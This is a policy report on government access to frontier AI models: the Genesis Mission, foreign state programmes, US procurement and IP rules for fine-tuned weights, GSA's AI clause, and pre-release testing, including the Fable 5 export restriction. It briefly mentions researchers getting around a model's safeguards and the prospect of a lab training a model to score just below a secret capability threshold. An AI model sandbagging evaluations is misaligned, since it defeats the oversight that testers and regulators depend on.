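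The template makes it possible for tacit knowledge to pass between the parties. Company staff may work at a national laboratory if they follow its rules on access and safety. The parties must keep training logs, including the settings of each run, in enough detail to reproduce the results. Manufacturers learned to build wartime radar in much the same way. The terms do not require a frontier lab's staff to teach, and it is unclear how much they would reveal about their general methods while helping with a fusion model. Either party can also end the collaboration with a national laboratory at 30 days' notice.

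### Paying for the Genesis Mission

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and industry's contributions had reached $2.5 billion by late November, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The totals are not directly comparable, because industry's consists of computing, access to models and similar in-kind contributions. Congress has not set aside the $5 billion for the mission. Both chambers rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a draft Senate bill would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. As of late November, Congress had not passed the fiscal year 2027 budget, and the department was running on the previous year's funding until 11 December.

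This is the background to a complaint that the department is diverting money from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, rejected reports of such diversion in an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The complaint is plausible on its face. When Congress votes little new money for a programme and agencies still commit billions to it, some of that money has presumably been taken from other work. But an agency can also count existing work as part of the mission without changing the research. The headline totals do not separate diverted money from relabelled work, so they cannot show whether Gil or his critics are right.

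Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He wants Congress to spend more on research and to pass a law making the mission permanent, because a later president could revoke the order. This uncertainty gives the labs a reason to offer credits, which they can stop offering, and to be careful about giving anything they could not take back.

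### What other governments get

Britain has asked for less from AI labs than the United States has, and has paid less. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are voluntary and have no legal force, so a company could withdraw without breaking a contract. They set out plans to use the companies' models in public services, to share information on security and, in OpenAI's case, to explore investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and to open an automated materials laboratory in the country. The memoranda do not give Britain model weights or company shares, and they do not commit it to buy anything. Britain gets early access and goodwill, which may be worth having. (The companies' testing arrangements with the UK's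 AI Security Institute are a separate subject.)

South Korea has more leverage because it helps to pay for developing the models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) without relying on foreign ones. The ministry supplies computing capacity and data, and can help to pay for researchers recruited from abroad, which is the only movement of staff under the scheme. It reviews the teams periodically and drops the weaker ones. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, whose model used components from the Chinese company Alibaba. The companies own their models, but the teams that remained after that review had published their models' weights, so anyone, including the state, can run them.

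The IndiaAI Mission works in a similar way but spreads its money more widely. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for it over five years, much of it to subsidise computing. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a model for Indian languages, and Sarvam received six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia processors. Sarvam kept its model and published the weights of two versions in early 2026. The call for proposals allowed equity investment as well as grants, so India's programme, unusually, could make the state a part-owner of a developer.

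Twenty universities, research institutes, companies and computing centres began work in February 2025 on OpenEuroLLM, a European Union project to build open models for European languages. No frontier lab is involved. The budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. EU grant agreements are binding and normally leave results with the participants who produce them, but the public gets these models because openness is the purpose of the project. OpenAI's promised credits to the Genesis Mission alone are worth several times OpenEuroLLM's budget.

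| Arrangement | Binding? | Who owns the model | Must weights be open? | What the state provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis memoranda | Normally not | The company | No | Possible collaboration |
| Genesis project awards | Yes | Whoever develops it, or as the parties agree | Only under the open-source version | Grants, data, supercomputers |
| UK memoranda | No | The company | No | No committed payment |
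| South Korean project | Yes, with periodic reviews | The company | Teams have published them | Computing, data, help with recruitment |
| IndiaAI Mission | Yes, for funded developers | The company, in which the state may invest | Sarvam has published them | Subsidised computing, grants or equity |
| OpenEuroLLM | Yes | The participants | Yes, as the project's purpose | €20.6 million |

None of these arrangements transfers a company's researchers to the state, and none gives a government ownership of a frontier lab's existing model. A national laboratory can own weights under a Genesis award only if it helped to make them. South Korea and India got usable weights by paying companies that were behind the leaders and needed computing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have many other customers and investors, and the governments that deal with them have so far settled for access.

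## Who owns models, data and inventions under a US government contract

A company that develops something under a US government contract usually owns it, even when the government has paid for all the work. The government gets a licence, and its scope depends on whether the work is an invention, software or data. Officials wrote these rules long before anyone sold language models, and a fine-tuned model does not clearly fit any of these categories. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, drafted an AI clause that would make the government the owner of any model a company customised for it.

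### Inventions and march-in rights

Before 1980 federal agencies generally kept the patents on inventions they had paid for, and companies licensed few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year lets a contractor keep title to any invention it conceives, or first gets to work, during federally funded research. The contractor has to report the invention, choose within two years whether to keep title, and apply for a patent. In return the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention or to have others use it on its behalf. An agency could therefore pay a rival company to make the invention for government use, but the rival could not sell it to anyone else.

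The Act protects only small businesses, universities and other non-profit organisations. President Reagan extended similar terms to large companies by memorandum in 1983, as far as other laws allowed. A frontier lab with thousands of employees therefore relies on executive policy, which is easier to change than a statute. Separate laws give the government title to inventions that large contractors make under Department of Energy and NASA contracts, unless the agency waives it.

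Bayh-Dole also gives agencies "march-in rights", the power to make an owner license an invention to someone else on reasonable terms. An agency may march in if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if the owner is not meeting a public-use requirement in federal regulations, or if the owner has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades, although campaigners repeatedly asked the National Institutes of Health to use it on expensive medicines. In August 2025, during a wider dispute between the Trump administration and Harvard, the Commerce Department threatened to use it on patents from the university's federally funded research.

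Against a frontier lab the threat would be weak. March-in rights reach only inventions made with federal money, and the labs pay for their main research with investors' money and patent little of it. (The government can also use any US patent without the owner's consent if it pays compensation, but that power comes from a different law.)

### Who paid for the software

For software and technical data, the Pentagon's procurement rules look at who paid for the development. The company normally keeps ownership in every case, and what varies is the government's licence:

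- Unlimited rights apply when the government paid for all of the development. It may use, change and disclose the software for any purpose and let anyone else do the same.
- Government purpose rights apply when both sides paid. The government may share the software for its own purposes, which include letting a competitor of the developer work on it under a government contract, but not for commercial ones. After five years, or another agreed period, these rights become unlimited.
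- Restricted rights apply to non-commercial software that the company developed at its own expense. The government may run it on one computer at a time, keep back-up copies and show it to certain contractors who promise confidentiality. Privately funded technical data come with similar "limited rights", which let the government use the data internally.
- The ordinary commercial licence applies to software that the company also sells to the public. The government accepts the seller's usual terms unless they conflict with federal law or do not meet the agency's needs.

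Labs usually sell AI as a commercial product, so their usage policies normally come with the model. That is why the Pentagon had to demand "any lawful use" as a contract term.

What the government gets also depends on procedure. Before the award, a company must list whatever it intends to deliver with restrictions, and it must then mark the files. If it forgets, the government may have unlimited rights in them. Officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of a program that they can practicably separate, so a company can keep restricted rights in one privately funded module of a larger publicly funded system. A licence is of little use for something the government never receives. Some contracts give an agency up to three years after the work to order software that the company produced during it, but otherwise the agency has to ask for delivery at the start.

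Civilian agencies usually get unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, with no intermediate category for mixed funding. They too buy commercial software on commercial terms.

### Why model weights are an awkward fit

Weights may not count as software under the defence rules. The rules define a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that makes a computer perform an operation. They define a database as a collection of data that a computer can process, and treat it as technical data. A file of weights fits the definition of a database better, because it does nothing until a separate program reads it. But that program may be short and generic, and nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights, so a lab could reasonably argue that the weights are the rules the computer follows.

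Whether weights count as software or technical data affects what the government may do with them. If privately funded, non-commercial weights are software, the government may run them on only one computer at a time, which is hardly practical for a model that needs a cluster of processors. If they are technical data, it may use them internally without that limit. The difference could be larger for a commercial model, because the government takes commercial software on the seller's terms but gets a standard licence to technical data regardless of those terms. The Genesis Mission template settles the question by defining weights as data, and a careful lab would agree a definition in any contract that involved delivering a model.

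Fine-tuning causes more trouble because the government's rights can bear little relation to what each side spent. A lab may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model that an agency pays a few hundred thousand to tune. Ordinary fine-tuning can slightly change most of the model's weights, so nobody can point to the part the government paid for. If the tuned weights are a publicly funded product, the government could publish them, even though they do nearly everything the base model does. If they are a jointly funded product, it could give them to another contractor and, after five years, to anyone.

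A lab can largely avoid this by putting the tuning into an adapter, a small separate file of weights that alters the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. The publicly funded part is then easy to identify, and it is useless without the base model.

Federal rules still count a product as commercial if the seller has made only minor modifications for the government, so the lab could also argue that a lightly tuned model qualifies. If it does, the lab's ordinary licence would apply regardless of who paid for the tuning. It is unclear how much tuning counts as minor, since tuning can change every number in a model and barely affect its behaviour, or change very few and remove its safeguards.

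### Agreements with negotiated terms

Agencies and companies can avoid some of these problems by negotiating, and there are two established ways of doing it.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and its own intellectual property to a joint project. The partner may contribute money as well, but the laboratory may not pay the partner, so the government cannot use a CRADA to buy a model. A company normally keeps what its own employees invent, and the laboratory must offer it the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to what the laboratory's employees invent. The government keeps a free licence to both sets of inventions. The laboratory must keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold information produced in the project for up to five years. These terms suit an AI lab that wants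 to work with government scientists.

Other transaction agreements, which the Department of Energy offers to Genesis project teams, do allow payment. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for research and prototypes, and if a competitively chosen prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without a new competition. Its 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million, were prototype agreements. Neither Bayh-Dole nor the defence data-rights categories apply to other transaction agreements automatically, so a lab can negotiate to keep its weights off government systems and limit what the government does with the model. The government can also ask for more than the standard rules would give it. The outcome depends on who needs the agreement more and whether the agency's negotiators understand what they are buying.

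### GSA's March draft

GSA mostly buys commercial products, on contracts that normally include the vendor's commercial licence. Its draft AI clause, published on 6 March 2026, did not mention vendors' standard terms, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, discussed the draft in the context of the government's public break with Anthropic.

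GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government ownership of every "custom development", meaning any modification, configuration or enhancement of an AI system that a contractor made specifically for the government under the contract. The term expressly included changes to a model through training or fine-tuning. The contractor had to reserve customised models for the government's exclusive use, treat them as the government's confidential information, and get written permission before benefiting from them in any other way. When the contract ended, it had to delete its copies unless the government directed otherwise.

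The vendor kept the underlying system, its base models, anything it had developed before the contract, and anything it had developed independently without using the government's confidential information. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that this background property could be hard to distinguish from an enhancement made for the government. This is very hard for a fine-tuned model, because both are in the same file.

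The government would also have received an irrevocable licence to use the whole AI system for the duration of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. So a lab would presumably have had to switch off any filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. The rule would have done the most harm to labs that relied on contracts and filters to prevent misuse.

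The clause overrode any conflicting vendor terms and applied even to labs that had no contract with the government. If a consulting firm sold an agency a tool that used a lab's model, the firm was responsible for the lab's compliance. The one exception was that the agency and the contractor could jointly revise the intellectual property terms for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have kept its usual terms.

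### What changed in June

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It explained in the official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that the subject was complex enough to need public comment before it acted. The new draft applied only to large language models that processed government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the main purpose of a purchase.

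The licence became much narrower. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, it was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. It covered only the model's commercially available features and the functions needed for that work, and it remained irrevocable while the work lasted.

Vendors also gained a new category of property called "background data", meaning existing proprietary content and reference material that a model might use in its answers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that vendors kept ownership of this material in its original form, and of their base models. Vendors also did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. The March draft had no such exemption and let the government ask for documents on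 a system's logic and decision-making.

Lawyers disagree about whether the June text still bans policy-based refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the ban among the provisions that stayed. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) says GSA removed it, along with the "any lawful" licence. The second reading is more likely to be right. The March text listed the ban among the licence rights, and Venable's summary of the June list includes the neighbouring items but not the ban. GSA could have moved it to another paragraph, but a flat ban would also fit poorly with a licence restricted to a product's commercially available features.

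The June draft barely softened the terms on custom developments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the text, under which the government "will own" all government data and custom developments. Customised models were still for the government's exclusive use, and the vendor still needed written permission to use them for anyone else. The only concession was that the paragraph on exclusive use began with the condition "If there is a requirement for custom developments", which might limit the vendor's duty of exclusivity to contracts that call for a customised model. The sentence on ownership had no such condition.

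The June draft left vendors worse off in one respect. Pullin and colleagues point out that it dropped the provision that let the two sides revise terms for a particular order, and that any adjustment now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

### One fine-tuned model under five sets of terms

Suppose an Army maintenance office wants a model to diagnose vehicle faults. A lab takes a base model it built with its own money, fine-tunes it on the Army's repair records and delivers the result. During the work, one of the lab's engineers devises a patentable tuning method. The Army could buy this work under a defence contract or through GSA.

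The first three columns of the table apply the defence rules and differ in who pays for the tuning. In these columns, the tuned weights count as non-commercial software and as a separate product from the base model, though a lawyer could dispute both points. The last two columns apply GSA's drafts, under which it makes no difference who pays.

| | Lab pays for tuning | Both pay | Government pays | GSA's March draft | GSA's June draft |
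|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Lab owns them; Army has a commercial licence | Same | Same | Lab owns them; Army may use the model for any lawful purpose | Lab owns them; Army may use the model for the contracted work |
| Tuned weights | Lab owns them; Army has restricted rights | Lab owns them; Army has government purpose rights, then unlimited rights | Lab owns them; Army has unlimited rights | Government owns them; lab may use them only for the contract | Government owns them; lab may use them only for the contract |
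| Repair records | Army keeps them; the contract limits the lab's use | Same | Same | Government owns them; lab may not train other models on them | Same, and lab may not sell or license them |
| Model's answers | Normally the Army's, under the lab's terms | Same | Same | Government owns them | Government owns them, even if they derive from the lab's background data |
| Tuning method | Lab owns it; no government licence | Lab may keep title; government has a licence and march-in rights | Same | Government may claim it as a custom development | Government may claim it as a custom development |

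Mixed funding affects the government's rights in the tuned weights, because the defence rules give it a middle category of rights in jointly funded software. Bayh-Dole treats a partly funded invention the same as a fully funded one, so the lab could pay 90 per cent of the cost and still owe the government a permanent licence to the tuning method.

The entries for the tuning method under the GSA drafts are the least certain in the table. If the engineer developed the method for this job, it could count as a design or enhancement made specifically for the government, which the government would own. The lab would keep the method if it could show that it had developed it independently, but that would be hard to show if the engineer had tested the method on the Army's confidential records. A procurement clause cannot override the rights that Bayh-Dole gives a small business or a university on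 a research contract, but large companies have no such statutory protection.

The biggest difference is in the tuned weights. If the Army had unlimited rights, it could give the weights to another contractor to improve, and the lab could still sell the same model to a trucking company. Under either GSA draft, the lab could not sell the model to anyone, but the Army might not be able to do much with it either. Once the contract ended, the Army would need the lab's permission to run the model, as would a national laboratory that owns fine-tuned weights under a Genesis award. The June exemption might also let the lab refuse to hand over a copy, unless the exemption covers only documentation or the lab's own weights. The lab would also have to delete custom developments when the contract ended, so it could destroy the only copy of a model the government owns.

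An agency that wanted to keep using the model would therefore have to order delivery of the weights and negotiate a licence to the base model that outlasted the contract. Without those terms, ownership mostly gives the government a veto over what the lab does with the tuned model. That veto has some value if the repair records are sensitive, but little if the Army wanted independence from the lab.

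### Objections from industry

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that government ownership would extend to ordinary product development. It gave the example of a company that improves a fraud-detection feature for customers worldwide and makes minor adjustments for a government customer. The company might be unsure whether it could keep selling the improvement, so it might build a separate government version and update it less often, which would leave agencies with older technology. The association argued that in ordinary commercial practice the vendor owns custom work and the customer licenses it for the length of the contract.

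The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, proposed a more moderate rule. The government would have unlimited rights in custom developments, as it often does in work it has paid for, and the contractor could use them too. This seems the better compromise for most work. The agency could take a customised tool to another supplier, and the vendor could reuse what it had learned. But the rule would not suit a model trained on confidential records, because reusing the model might expose records it had memorised.

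Vendors also objected to the definition of outputs. The June draft defined them as everything the model generated under the contract, "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called this circular because a vendor's manual would be protected until a model quoted it, and would then become government property. The Business Software Alliance noted that outputs also included logs and other system records that companies use to find faults and security breaches.

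The drafts also barred vendors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers, and gave the government ownership of its feedback, including feedback generated automatically. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that a company that discovered a defect while working for an agency might be unable to use that information to fix its commercial product. Read literally, the text could have that effect when the feedback contained government data, though GSA probably did not intend it. The ban on training is easier to defend, because an agency cannot check what a model has absorbed from its records, and the Business Software Alliance itself conceded that removing particular data from a trained model is not technically feasible.

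The remaining complaints came mostly from companies that do not build models. An integrator cannot transfer rights in a lab's base model and can rarely make the lab accept government terms. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, raised a similar concern with GSA in June about contractors' liability for their AI subcontractors. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to other parts of the draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the requirement for "unbiased" models.

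### GSA's case and the clause now in force

GSA presents the clause as a safeguard for government data, which is also the best argument for the government owning custom models. A tuned model may have memorised an agency's records, so a ban on reusing those records would be incomplete if the vendor could sell the model. The March draft also required open formats and prohibited arrangements that created dependence on a vendor. Protecting data and avoiding dependence are good reasons for the government to control some custom models, but they do not justify owning all of them. A configuration or workflow that contains no government information poses no risk to government data, and a broad licence could prevent dependence on the vendor.

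Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, suggested a more precise principle in his comment on the June draft: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship." GSA moved towards this in the final text. Subcontractors now have to accept the clause's requirements only if they handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). An agency spokesperson told Will that GSA had used the comments to reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial companies.

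The final text addresses several of the complaints about intellectual property. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that background data now include material a vendor develops independently of the contract, as well as what it had beforehand. Outputs no longer include the underlying background data, other companies' proprietary data or technical information that the system generates, so a manual quoted in an output still belongs to its owner. The clause also applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses an AI tool internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

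Neither Wiley's list of changed definitions nor Will's account of GSA's changes mentions custom developments. The revised clause therefore probably still gives the government ownership of fine-tuned models, although GSA could have changed the paragraph on ownership without changing the definition. A lab that signs a contract containing the clause should assume it cannot resell a model it has tuned for an agency.

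GSA also strengthened its position in one place, its right to suspend use of a model. Under the June draft it could suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and now it can do so at any time. Suspension costs the vendor revenue but takes none of its property, and a customer can usually stop using a product anyway.

GSA announced the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from GSA's own procurement regulation, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts for commercial products. For other existing contracts, the contracting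 officer decides whether to add it, so in December 2026 two agencies could be using the same model under different terms. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some vendors welcomed the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

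## Government access to models before release

Governments can also use some models before they go on sale. Since 2024, leading American labs have voluntarily let government scientists test unreleased models, without giving up ownership. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, a leading role in this work. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted a new Anthropic model that government testers had already examined, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

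### What a lab hands over

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

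Testers can learn a lot by querying a model through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers. If the model has its usual safeguards, they mostly learn how well those safeguards work. To learn what the model could do without them, testers need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST says developers frequently provide. Such a version is more sensitive than anything the lab sells to the public, but querying it does not give testers the weights. NIST did not say whether any lab had handed over weights. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testing on a network cut off from the internet requires installing the model there, although the lab or its cloud provider could keep control of the installed copy.

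In describing the agreements, NIST leaves out the confidentiality terms but mentions that evaluators from across government may take part, so a lab's secrets may reach people well beyond CAISI. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, which gives the lab some protection whatever its agreement provides.

Control over publication matters more than ownership of the findings, since reports by federal employees generally carry no US copyright. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator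 Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported instruction (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

A lab does not have to act on what the testers find. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". But the government would also know about any serious finding a lab ignored, and could use its other powers in response.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests by agreement. It has no legal power to demand a model, and it does not certify models as safe. Its testing arrangement has evidently also given intelligence agencies access to a model. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Mythos is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

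### The June 2026 executive order

In May, Trump abandoned a draft order that would have asked for 90 days' access to models before release. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

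The order applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that the agencies set in secret. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the order names no labs, it could cover a small company's model and leave out a large company's. A model that is dangerous for another reason, such as helping people make biological weapons, would not qualify on that ground.

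Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that a company cannot contest this label or see the benchmark behind it. The company can refuse only the next step, which is giving the government access to the model. He is right about the order's text, which lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". However, the label alone has no legal consequence under the order, and the NSA can hardly measure an unreleased model that a lab refuses to show it. A more practical problem is that most lab staff have no security clearance, as a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out, so the people who build a model may not be allowed to know how the government judges it.

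Under the framework a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer, because those partners come first.
- It can choose the trusted partners together with the government. They get early use of the model, partly so that they can defend critical infrastructure.

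The order does not define "access", so it could mean anything from an interface to a copy of the weights. It requires "appropriate" protection for the developer's intellectual property, along with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, permitted use, disclosure and the risk of a government insider leaking the model. A lab would presumably want the rules on use to forbid fine-tuning, and perhaps any use beyond testing. It would also want those rules in a contract, because under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

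Trump also ruled out a licensing system, with a disclaimer that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. Just Security argues that he could not have created one anyway without a statutory basis, and the order invokes no statute. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results. But Trump's disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included the Commerce Department's power over exports.

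### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. As worded, the directive also covered the British testers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

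The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. It said that the weakness was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models already had, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It nevertheless agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

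The restriction fit the government's legal powers better than its concern about weak safeguards, which an American criminal can exploit as easily as a foreign one. Export law restricts foreigners' access to technology, and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department could therefore present a safety recall as an export restriction.

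Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm reports that a US official confirmed the department had issued the directive. The technology consultancy Digital Applied (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific item. That is plausible, though neither Anthropic nor Greenberg Traurig says what type of directive it was.

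The legal argument for the restriction looks weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a strained fit. Somebody who queries a model on Anthropic's servers receives only answers, and the bureau has said that potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release. The department could in principle have added the model to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights. Anthropic complied, and the restriction ended after 18 days, apparently without a court ruling on these questions.

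The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

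By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had just treated as grounds for withdrawing a product.

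Anthropic also made a new promise to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work beside government evaluators during the tests, and separate teams would work on shared research priorities. The company also offered a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic keeps its staff and its model weights. But after the dispute, the government had a claim on researchers' time and computing capacity that export law would not have given it.

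### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released them publicly on 9 July. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had not yet signed an agreement in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models.

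All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. That month, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether labs may still share models with foreign governments. The last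 question matters to the British institute, whose work depends on American labs.

A lab could train a model to score just below a published threshold, which is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret. That argument does not explain why the government also withholds the participants' names and the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the Cato Institute (2026) criticised both omissions. A trusted partner also gets a powerful model before its competitors, and critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

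The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The NSA also uses these models. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). A lab that submits a model for testing is therefore showing it to an agency that may want it for hacking, so the rules on use, which are unpublished, are important.

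### Release permit or security cooperation

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access and continuous consultation before any major launch, regardless of the order's terms. The labs have good reason to comply, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in mid-2026 and few investors would like a company whose product officials can switch off.

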